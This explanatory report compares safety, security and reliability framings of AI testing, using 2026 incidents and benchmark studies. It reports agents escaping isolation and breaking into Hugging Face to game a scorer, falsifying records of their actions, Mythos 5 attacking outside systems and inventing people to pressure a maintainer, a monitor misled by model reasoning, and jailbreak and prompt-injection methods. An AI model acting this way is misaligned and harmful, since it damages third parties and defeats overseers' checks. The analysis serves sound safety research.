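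A reassuring reliability figure can hide a dangerous condition when it is an average, like the mileage of a robotaxi fleet. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The 82% figure is probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and because the model was right whenever it concluded that the exercise was a simulation. Even so, the risk evidently depends far more on whether a model is stuck than on how many runs it completes.

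Security specialists tended to see the incidents as a containment problem. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, had called a similar incident at OpenAI more of a containment story than an attacker story, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, neither company's models developed malicious intent, so what matters is which systems a model can reach and with what permissions. An advantage of this approach is that people can cut off a model's access without knowing why it misbehaves. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments.

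Isolation helps less in ordinary work, because an agent that sets infusion rates needs access to the pumps. Biased reasoning can also defeat a security measure. Anthropic tested a monitor that uses one AI model to review another's actions after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A security team that did not know about the bias would have no reason to hide the reasoning from its monitor, and might well include it as extra information.

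Treating this as an alignment problem means examining how the model was trained. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had early exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without the exercises, which employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, while the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic still could not find a single root cause.

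Better training would not have closed the connection, though, and even a model trained to avoid harm can attack the wrong company if its information is incorrect. This may partly explain Opus 4.7's behaviour, since it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic itself has used more than one vocabulary. TechSpot quotes it as blaming a "failure of operational security" and as admitting that its models are not "perfectly aligned". The two statements are compatible, because each break-in needed both an open connection and a model that used it to attack:

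$$P(\text{break-in}) = P(\text{open}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{open})$$

Either remedy would reduce the product of the two factors. In Anthropic's tests, the factors also had separate causes. People caused one by leaving the connection open, and the models' behaviour caused the other. At OpenAI, the models' behaviour affected both.

### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on very difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got past the controls isolating them from the internet, then broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four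 private code repositories, and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given an impossible task. They were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they expected it to check whether they had solved the exercise in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

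OpenAI lists both safety and security causes. Training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. The safeguards that protect customers were not running. In late May, staff had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know what this meant. OpenAI's technical report therefore groups the remedies under security, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

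The agents did not set out to hurt Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts checked contained small successful falsifications. An accident investigator can usually assume that a flight recorder has not falsified its data to pass a test. Here, the investigators had to be as suspicious of the evidence as a security specialist would be, even though the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and not the investigators.

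### The British test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left the internet connection open to measure what models might do in the hands of a capable attacker, so $P(\text{open})$ in the formula was 1. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

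A search for broken parts would find little here. The connection worked as AISI intended, and the agents did not break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems. Some misconfigured instructions made the exercise look impossible without going out of bounds, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This weakens the explanation that a model was merely mistaken about its surroundings. However, the evidence comes from simulations, and a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what drives its actions.

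### Should alignment researchers think like security engineers?

If a model can act like an attacker, perhaps developers should plan for the worst it could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in two 2017 dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had popularised the phrase "security mindset" for the habit of seeing how any system could be made to fail.

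Yudkowsky contrasts the security mindset with ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. If a thief might steal a file of passwords, an ordinarily paranoid engineer encrypts the file. An engineer with a security mindset instead stores only scrambled values that can be used to check a password but are very hard to turn back into one. The system then depends on fewer assumptions, including assumptions about attacks nobody has imagined. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI calls for the same discipline, because a system that searches hard enough for ways to reach its goal will find the gaps in its rules, even without malice.

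In other writing from those years, he argued that developers should never build an AI that looks for ways to cause harm and then try to stop it from succeeding. On this view, they should apply the rigour of security engineering to building a system that nobody needs to contain.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2023 reply, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that machine learning is a poor match for computer security. One small mistake can ruin a secure system, while trained networks usually tolerate changes to their parts and inexact training. Security engineers also face attackers who exist regardless of what they build, whereas a model becomes an adversary only if its training has already gone wrong. Anyone who assumes an adversary from the start is therefore assuming much of what the argument should prove.

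The 2026 incidents give each of them some support. In favour of Pope, ordinary changes to training and setup greatly reduced harmful behaviour, whereas a hole in an encryption scheme would not shrink this way. In the simulated exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. In separate tests on coding tasks, attempts to get out of the test environment fell from 59% to zero. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

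The models also responded to offers that a human intruder would not accept. When Anthropic's researchers changed the instructions so that the research model could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four steps of losing its target. A security engineer who thought only about keeping an intruder in or out might never have tried this remedy, which is much easier than building stronger barriers.

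But 33% is a terrible result if the remaining cases include a real company's database. Yudkowsky's warning about unimagined failures also looks sound, since Anthropic's checks before release had never included a hacking exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. Pope is right that an adversary appears only after alignment has failed, but in these cases it had failed, and the developers found out afterwards.

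Research on "AI control" offers a way to use worst-case thinking without settling that dispute. In *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had a strong model write programs and assumed that it might deliberately insert hidden flaws. A weaker, trusted model rated how suspicious each program looked, and people could inspect only a few. A red team then chose the strong model's strategy for getting flaws past these checks. The method assumes the worst about the model's intentions but relies on tests to establish what it can do.

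This division is sensible because developers can measure skills more easily than motives. But it works only if the red team is at least as good at cheating as the model it imitates. Control also does not explain the model's motives, which matter for the next training run. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

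### Hazards never needed a culprit

Intent matters less than the argument about adversaries can suggest. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm in a way that does not depend on who caused it, and Leveson argues that intent matters little to a designer. The danger in all three organisations' tests was that a model with hacking skills and no filters could reach systems whose owners had not agreed to a test. A hazard analyst could therefore have described that danger without deciding whether a model can intend anything.

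The analyst could then ask, as in STPA, which decisions would be unsafe. Examples include starting a run before checking the connection, letting a run continue after unexpected traffic appears, and setting an impossible task with no permitted way to give up. This list would have covered most of what went wrong at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI. It looks obvious in hindsight, but AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and treats alignment as an additional matter to investigate.

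Hazard analysts still need help from security when working out how a safeguard could fail. An analyst who listed only breakdowns and human error would have missed the possibility that hundreds of agents would pool their discoveries to get through a barrier. A threat model can include such agents if it counts a better test score as a possible goal, alongside money or revenge.

### Cause, remedy and responsibility

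Asking whether a person meant harm would put all these break-ins in one group. Asking how the models got out, what would have stopped them and who could have done it separates them again:

| Tests run by | How the models reached outside systems | Remedy specific to the case | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding left the connection open | Verify isolation and set requirements for testing partners | Anthropic and Irregular |
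| OpenAI | Agents got around the isolation | Strengthen the barriers and escalate warnings sooner | OpenAI |
| AISI | The institute had allowed internet access | Justify access for each test and monitor runs as they happen | AISI |

Retraining applies to every row, but the organisation that can do it is not always the one that ran the test. AISI can restrict the internet connection, but only Anthropic can change Mythos's training. If both organisations only called the incident a "safety failure", each might wait for the other to act. Anthropic avoided this in its own case by planning its fixes as if it alone were responsible, even though Irregular had built the test environments.

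The law has not settled who should pay for such damage. The University of Copenhagen (2026), in a note announcing an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, asks how to attribute liability for harm caused by runaway agents.

Human intent also keeps some of its importance. If an Anthropic employee had secretly ordered Mythos 5 to publish the malicious package, the same 15 systems would have run it and the same security company would have lost its credentials. But the police would have had a suspect, Anthropic would have needed to review who can give its models orders, and teaching Mythos 5 to give up on impossible tasks would not have stopped the employee from trying again.

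## What AI safety tests measure

OpenAI wrote a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It checks whether a model goes out of bounds when its task is very hard or impossible. Without the safeguards that protect customers, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but a reliability engineer would ask how many cases there were, a security engineer would ask whether anyone had tried to push the model out of bounds, and a safety engineer would ask what the model could have damaged.

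### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If OpenAI ran 100 cases, GPT-6 Astra's true rate on cases like these could still be as high as 3%. With 1,000 cases, it could be as high as 0.3%.

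SIL 4 allows a seldom-used function to fail at most once in 10,000 trials. To show that a model meets this limit, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in those trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about one in 6,300. The tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to one in 10,000.

Running 30,000 trials is far easier with a chatbot than with a missile, but making the trials resemble real use is harder. A random check of 3,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would have had an 88% chance of missing all six that involved break-ins. Someone who found none would have put the rate below one in 1,000. That estimate would have been correct for that mixture of tasks, but a dozen runs of Anthropic's later exercise, which had no permitted solution, would have revealed more.

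### When the attempts come from an attacker

Imagine a chatbot that refuses 99.9% of attempts to get a poison recipe. For an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing a recipe it should withhold each time an attacker asks, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting it. Reliability engineers use the same calculation in reverse when they take 3,000 trials without a failure as grounds for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

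Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker rewords a trick that the developer has trained the model to refuse, trying 1,000 versions may be little more likely to succeed than trying one. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance than the formula suggests. If the chance of success starts at one in 1,000 and rises by another one in 1,000 after every 100 attempts, the chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts is over 99%. Whoever finds a wording that works can also publish it, and the next person may need only one attempt. A refusal rate of 99.9% therefore depends as much on which attempts the testers made as on the model.

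### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose a hospital's AI agent sets 200 infusion rates a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, which is one wrong rate every 50 days on average. If the pumps' dose limits stop 99 out of 100 wrong rates, one reaches a patient about every 14 years. Across 500 such hospitals, one reaches a patient every ten days. An agent that writes appointment letters with the same error rate may cause nothing worse than a missed appointment, so the error rate alone does not show how much harm the errors can do.

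### Safety scores that follow capability

Many published safety scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) checked whether these benchmarks measure anything that would not improve anyway with general progress in AI.

The study collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. It combined these into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. It then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings were identical, and −100% means that one was the reverse of the other. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

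| Benchmark | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer, as judged by another model | 79% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Calibration error | Express confidence that matches how often it is right | 20% |
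| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refuse disguised harmful requests | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP | Lack knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A developer can raise such a score by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this "safetywashing", whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

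BBQ, a benchmark for bias, includes ambiguous questions, where the text does not settle the answer and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. It also includes control questions, whose answers are in the text. The control questions mostly test reading, so scores on them had a 77% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind and other developers nevertheless reported these scores as a measure of safety.

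Even the choice of formula can change what a test measures. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is the average squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy on average, so the second scores better only because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20% for a formula that isolates the error in confidence.

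A benchmark can still be relevant to safety when its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If a better vision system makes a car hit fewer people, the car is safer, even though the improvement came from general progress. Ren and colleagues mainly address where safety researchers should put their effort, and they recommend problems that more capable models will not solve by themselves. This advice is sensible as long as developers can wait for the better vision system before releasing the car.

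The sample was also small, at 26 models. With that many, a measured correlation of 40%, Ren and colleagues' cutoff for a low correlation, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to almost 70%. The results at the top and bottom of the table are more trustworthy than those near the cutoff.

The benchmarks in the table also measure different properties. Calibration tests measure reliability, jailbreak tests measure security, and WMDP measures knowledge that could contribute to serious harm. If a company averaged the results into a single safety score, a more capable model could gain on TruthfulQA what it lost on WMDP, leaving the average unchanged even though the model would be more useful to someone building a weapon.

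### Safety as a part of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat safety as one of four dimensions of reliability. They derived the dimensions from standards in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and split them into 12 measures:

| Dimension | What they measured | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | Ran each task five times |
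| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request | Introduced faults with a probability of 20%, changed formats and wrote five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, plus the Brier score | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
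| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Had another AI model review the agent's actions |

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why average accuracy is not enough. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent completes task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and fails the other four, so it scores 1. The other completes each task in three runs out of five, so it scores $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. People can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does. An agent that fails every task every time would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

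Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Working as agents, the models did 165 general tasks, such as finding information online and working with files. They also did 26 customer service tasks for an airline, in which they could change bookings and issue refunds. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but the study left out 24 in which earlier research had found errors.

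Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Agents often failed tasks they had completed in another run. They handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the user reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

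Greater accuracy can't yet be assumed to make agents reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but point out that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their figures may even overstate the progress in reliability, because predictability makes up a third of the overall score and they measure it with the Brier score alone. Among agents that already complete most of their tasks, the Brier score tends to improve with accuracy, even if the agents get no better at recognising when they will fail.

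The results for safety were better. The most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules, and serious breaches were rare. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This agrees with *Safetywashing*, since some measures of safety still improved with capability two years after that paper, while consistency did not.

Including safety in a reliability study helps people distinguish between two agents that each complete 80% of their tasks, if one misplaces files when it fails and the other deletes them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters.

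The disadvantage is that "safety" acquires a very narrow meaning. The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{breach}) \times \text{average severity of a breach}$$

where a minor breach has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a serious breach in one task out of 100 scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a minor breach in four tasks out of 100. If the serious breach is the permanent loss of a company's records and the minor one is a misfiled document, few companies would consider the two agents equally safe.

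The score also covers only breaches of rules that someone wrote down beforehand. A hospital's agent that used an adult formula for a child would score a perfect 1 if no rule mentioned children. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if those runs were independent, an agent that committed no serious breach in them could still commit one in every 43 runs on average. The study does not cover attacks, apart from a rule against letting customers talk the agent out of company policy.

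Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that an agent can score well on reliability while pursuing goals its user does not share. They also say they cannot use the engineering definition of reliability directly because it requires a clear definition of failure, a description of how people will use the system, and a set of operating conditions, and AI agents have none of these yet. They considered "dependability", the umbrella term used by Avizienis and colleagues, but rejected it partly because it includes availability and maintainability, which they leave out.

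Reviewers' comments prompted consideration of a title that emphasized measurement more than definition, but the paper kept its original title because people were already citing it and a change would have caused confusion. A reader of the full paper will know what "safety" means there, but someone who sees only a safety score of 0.99 may assume that the score covers attacks and every kind of harm.

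### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, measures a kind of reliability without involving harm or attackers. It has 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis, and a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully correct:

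$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

The 59% figure is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 75 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives 15 wrong answers. A model that answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest gives eight wrong answers and leaves 72 questions without a full answer. The second model misleads people less often but is much less useful.

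More knowledgeable models do not always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly, yet it guessed on more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly. The small model LFM3-1.7B guessed on 8% of such questions, one of the lowest rates. The benchmark therefore measures something that capability alone does not explain, which *Safetywashing* recommends as a goal for test designers.

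Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its questions in October, removing those that had become too easy and adding new ones, so rates from before and after the change are not comparable. In September, it had reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. November's 59% for OpenAI's next model therefore does not show that the newer model was worse than GPT-6 Astra.

The rate also gives a wrong treaty date the same weight as a wrong drug dose. A hospital that wanted to use one of these models would need to test it on questions its staff ask, with the reference works they use, and decide which errors could hurt someone. Artificial Analysis counts the result towards its Intelligence Index, which measures capability, and does not claim that the rate measures safety.

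### Adversarial examples

In the 2010s, researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people would not notice. They called such pictures adversarial examples. Researchers usually studied them for security reasons, since someone might use them to fool a car's camera or get a banned image past a filter.

Researchers agreed on rules so that they could compare defences. Typically, the attacker starts with a given picture and may change each pixel only slightly. Ren and colleagues used a limit of eight steps on a scale of 255, or about 3%. A program makes many small changes within this limit, each chosen to increase the classifier's error.

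Few real attackers have to follow such rules. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A person uploading a pirated film has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with visible changes.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should give at least one convincing example of a situation in which they apply. The paper accepts that researchers should consider future threats, but prefers cases based on the real world. It describes a rough outline of such a case as the "bare minimum".

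By that standard, a defence that works only against invisible changes is poor security research if nobody can name an attacker who has to keep the changes invisible. This is a strong argument about motivation, but it does not show how much effort the field wasted, which depends on what the researchers would otherwise have worked on and what they learned anyway.

Defenders of the research say it taught them how classifiers work. If an invisible change alters a classifier's answer, the classifier must be relying on patterns that people do not use, and it may also make mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Ren and colleagues report another argument, that neural networks may one day guide AI systems by scoring their actions. A system that searches hard enough for high scores could then find errors in the scoring. OpenAI's agents were seeking something similar when they attacked Hugging Face.

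*Safetywashing* also suggests that capability alone does not make classifiers resistant to adversarial attacks. Among classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes, this resistance had a −42% correlation with ordinary accuracy. The correlation was 98% for performance on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Researchers also categorize ImageNet-A as a test of adversarial robustness, but it essentially tests reliability on difficult images.

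Researchers have since applied these methods to language models. One technique adds a string of text to a harmful request and changes that string piece by piece, using calculations from inside a model, until the model is likely to comply. Ren and colleagues consider it the direct counterpart of the pixel attack. The attackers are easy to identify here. A user may want instructions that the model refuses to give, or someone may hide commands in a web page for an AI agent to read (prompt injection). Neither attacker needs to make the added text invisible.

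Security researchers now use methods developed for pictures, which partly vindicates the earlier work. This does not refute Gilmer and colleagues, because the methods became more useful for security once researchers applied them to attackers with a plausible goal. The original problem was more than a confusion of safety with security, since researchers who said "security" still left out the threat model. Loose terms may have made that omission easier to overlook, because the same experiment could count as security, as robustness or, in Saria and Subbaswamy's tutorial, as safety.

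### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Let $T$ be a fixed list of attacks and $A$ the set of everything an attacker could try. As before, $L(\theta, x)$ is how bad the answer to request $x$ is from a model with settings $\theta$. Since $T$ is part of $A$,

$$\max_{x \in T} L(\theta, x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in A} L(\theta, x)$$

A test that uses a fixed list of attacks can prove that a model is weak, but not that it is strong. Good results are especially doubtful if the developer has seen the list and trained the model to resist those attacks.

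Fixed attacks also become outdated. The language benchmark AdvGLUE consists of questions that researchers altered to fool the models BERT and RoBERTa. *Safetywashing* reports a 66% correlation between AdvGLUE scores and capability among newer models, compared with 62% for the same kinds of question without the alterations. The alterations made little difference, so this security test had become largely a test of language ability.

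The jailbreaks in that study are a better test of refusals, but they were also a fixed set. Their designers had developed them against other models, and nobody adapted them to the model under test, so the scores don't measure how well a model would resist an attacker who studied it. The scores' low correlations with capability show that they measured something other than capability, possibly how much effort each developer had put into training refusals.

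*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In general, a defence looks better against a fixed list of attacks than against people who know how it works and can change their approach. Researchers had already met this problem with image classifiers. Attackers have the advantage of responding to a defence after its developer has released it.

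An adaptive test is harder to repeat, since the result depends on the attackers' skill, time and access. A model may resist one team's attacks but not the next team's, as Anderson warned about tiger teams in 1972. Fixed lists remain useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability, or for comparing two versions of a model. The phrase "red teaming", whose use in AI is criticised by Khlaaf and Myers West, covers both kinds of test, from running a list of prompts to weeks of work by skilled attackers.

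### What a test report should state

A useful report names the property that a test measures and gives the information needed to interpret the result. For a hospital's infusion agent, three invented reports might look like this:

| Property | What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What counts as a failure, how many trials and failures there were, and how the trials compare with real use | In 30,000 cases drawn at random from last year's records, the agent never set a rate different from the prescription. The failure rate is below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. |
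| Security | Who the attackers were, what they wanted, what access they had, how long they tried and whether they could adapt | Five testers with access to the hospital network spent 200 hours trying to raise a patient's rate and changed their methods as they learned. One succeeded. |
| Safety | Which harms the analysts considered, in what setting, what other protections were in place, and who set the acceptable limit | With dose limits on and a nurse present, analysts estimate one serious overdose in 80 years at this hospital. Its safety board had set a limit of one in 50 years. |

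Every report should also identify the model version, its effort setting and the safeguards that were running. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers who present a higher score as progress on safety also state how closely that score correlates with general capability.

Rabanser and colleagues add that testers should repeat tasks, vary the wording and the software around the agent, and test again as the agent and that software change. They also want stricter requirements for agents that act without supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful if someone checks its work, but not if it sets infusion rates alone. The report should therefore state whether a person reviewed the agent's actions before they took effect during testing, and whether someone at the hospital will do the same.

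## How the labels affect institutions, incident reports and funding

When governments, AI companies and research funders decide which problems to take on, they often sort them under "safety" or "security". In 2025, Britain and the United States both renamed their public institutes for testing AI models. If the words themselves change what organisations do, the institutes' work should have changed after the renaming.

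### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said Britain could benefit from AI only if it dealt with the risks. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

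"Security" here mostly means national security and crime prevention. Computer security is included mainly because criminals and hostile states might use AI to attack computers. The list does not cover protecting AI systems themselves from attackers, such as hackers who might take over a hospital's infusion agent, although the institute does work with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority on computer security.

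The new remit explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with them elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance. He also maintained that the institute's work "won't change". In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better matched priorities the team had "always" had.

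That is only partly true. The institute's founding paper of November 2023 listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the societal effects the institute meant to evaluate. But the institute may have had little bias work to drop. Nearly a year before the renaming, Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that the British institute was narrowing safety to technical problems with future systems (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*).

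The website of the AI Security Institute shows what it was doing by late 2026:

| Subject | Ministers' position in February 2025 | The institute's work since |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | The main focus | Compares the hacking skills of open and closed models |
| Models that act against people's wishes | A possible future risk that Britain could not afford to ignore | Researches alignment and ways to control models |
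| Persuasion by chatbots | Not listed | Ran large experiments and published them in *Science* |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Excluded | Leaves bias to other parts of government |

The institute has expanded its work on alignment, which fits its old name at least as well as its new one. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund that began with £15 million from the institute and its partners. The institute now has over 100 technical staff. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* called the institute's August 2026 report on agents' unauthorised actions a "safety evaluation". The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) still describes the field as "AI safety and security".

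Critics had feared a bigger change. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and others were worried about a pivot from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It argued that using advanced models in military and intelligence work could threaten national security, because attackers can exploit the models' weaknesses. National security and computer security need separate names because a government that adopts AI for the first may weaken the second.

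The critics were right about bias, but if they expected the institute to give up on alignment, they have so far been mostly wrong. This case can't show what effect the name had by itself, because the same minister changed the name and the remit on the same day, and he could have dropped bias without changing the name. The institute's place in government may matter more than its name. The government's web page for the AI Security Institute now lists it under the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments, although the institute's own site still lists the science department.

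### The American centre

The American institute began with a much broader remit. Albergotti wrote in 2024 that it covered everything from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His department nevertheless told the centre to evaluate national security risks, focusing on demonstrable ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gave the centre computer security work, which included looking for hidden back doors and other weaknesses in foreign AI systems.

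So a centre with neither "safety" nor "security" in its name tests for many of the same dangers as the British institute. The American institute's priorities seem to have changed before its name did. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that instructions for its outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and included a request to reduce "ideological bias" instead.

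In both countries, testing for weapons and cyberattacks continued while social concerns became a lower priority. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) had reported a warning that a narrow definition might leave out ethical concerns such as bias. That month both governments had also declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The simplest explanation is that politicians changed their priorities and chose names to match. The names may then have helped the priorities last by affecting who applies for jobs and what officials ask for, but neither case provides a way to measure that effect.

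### Who decides whether a model is safe?

A dispute began in 2026 between people who work on AI safety and people who work on computer security. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, described it as a clash over how to keep AI under control and who gets to judge whether it is safe. The break-ins by AI agents that summer gave both sides material for their arguments.

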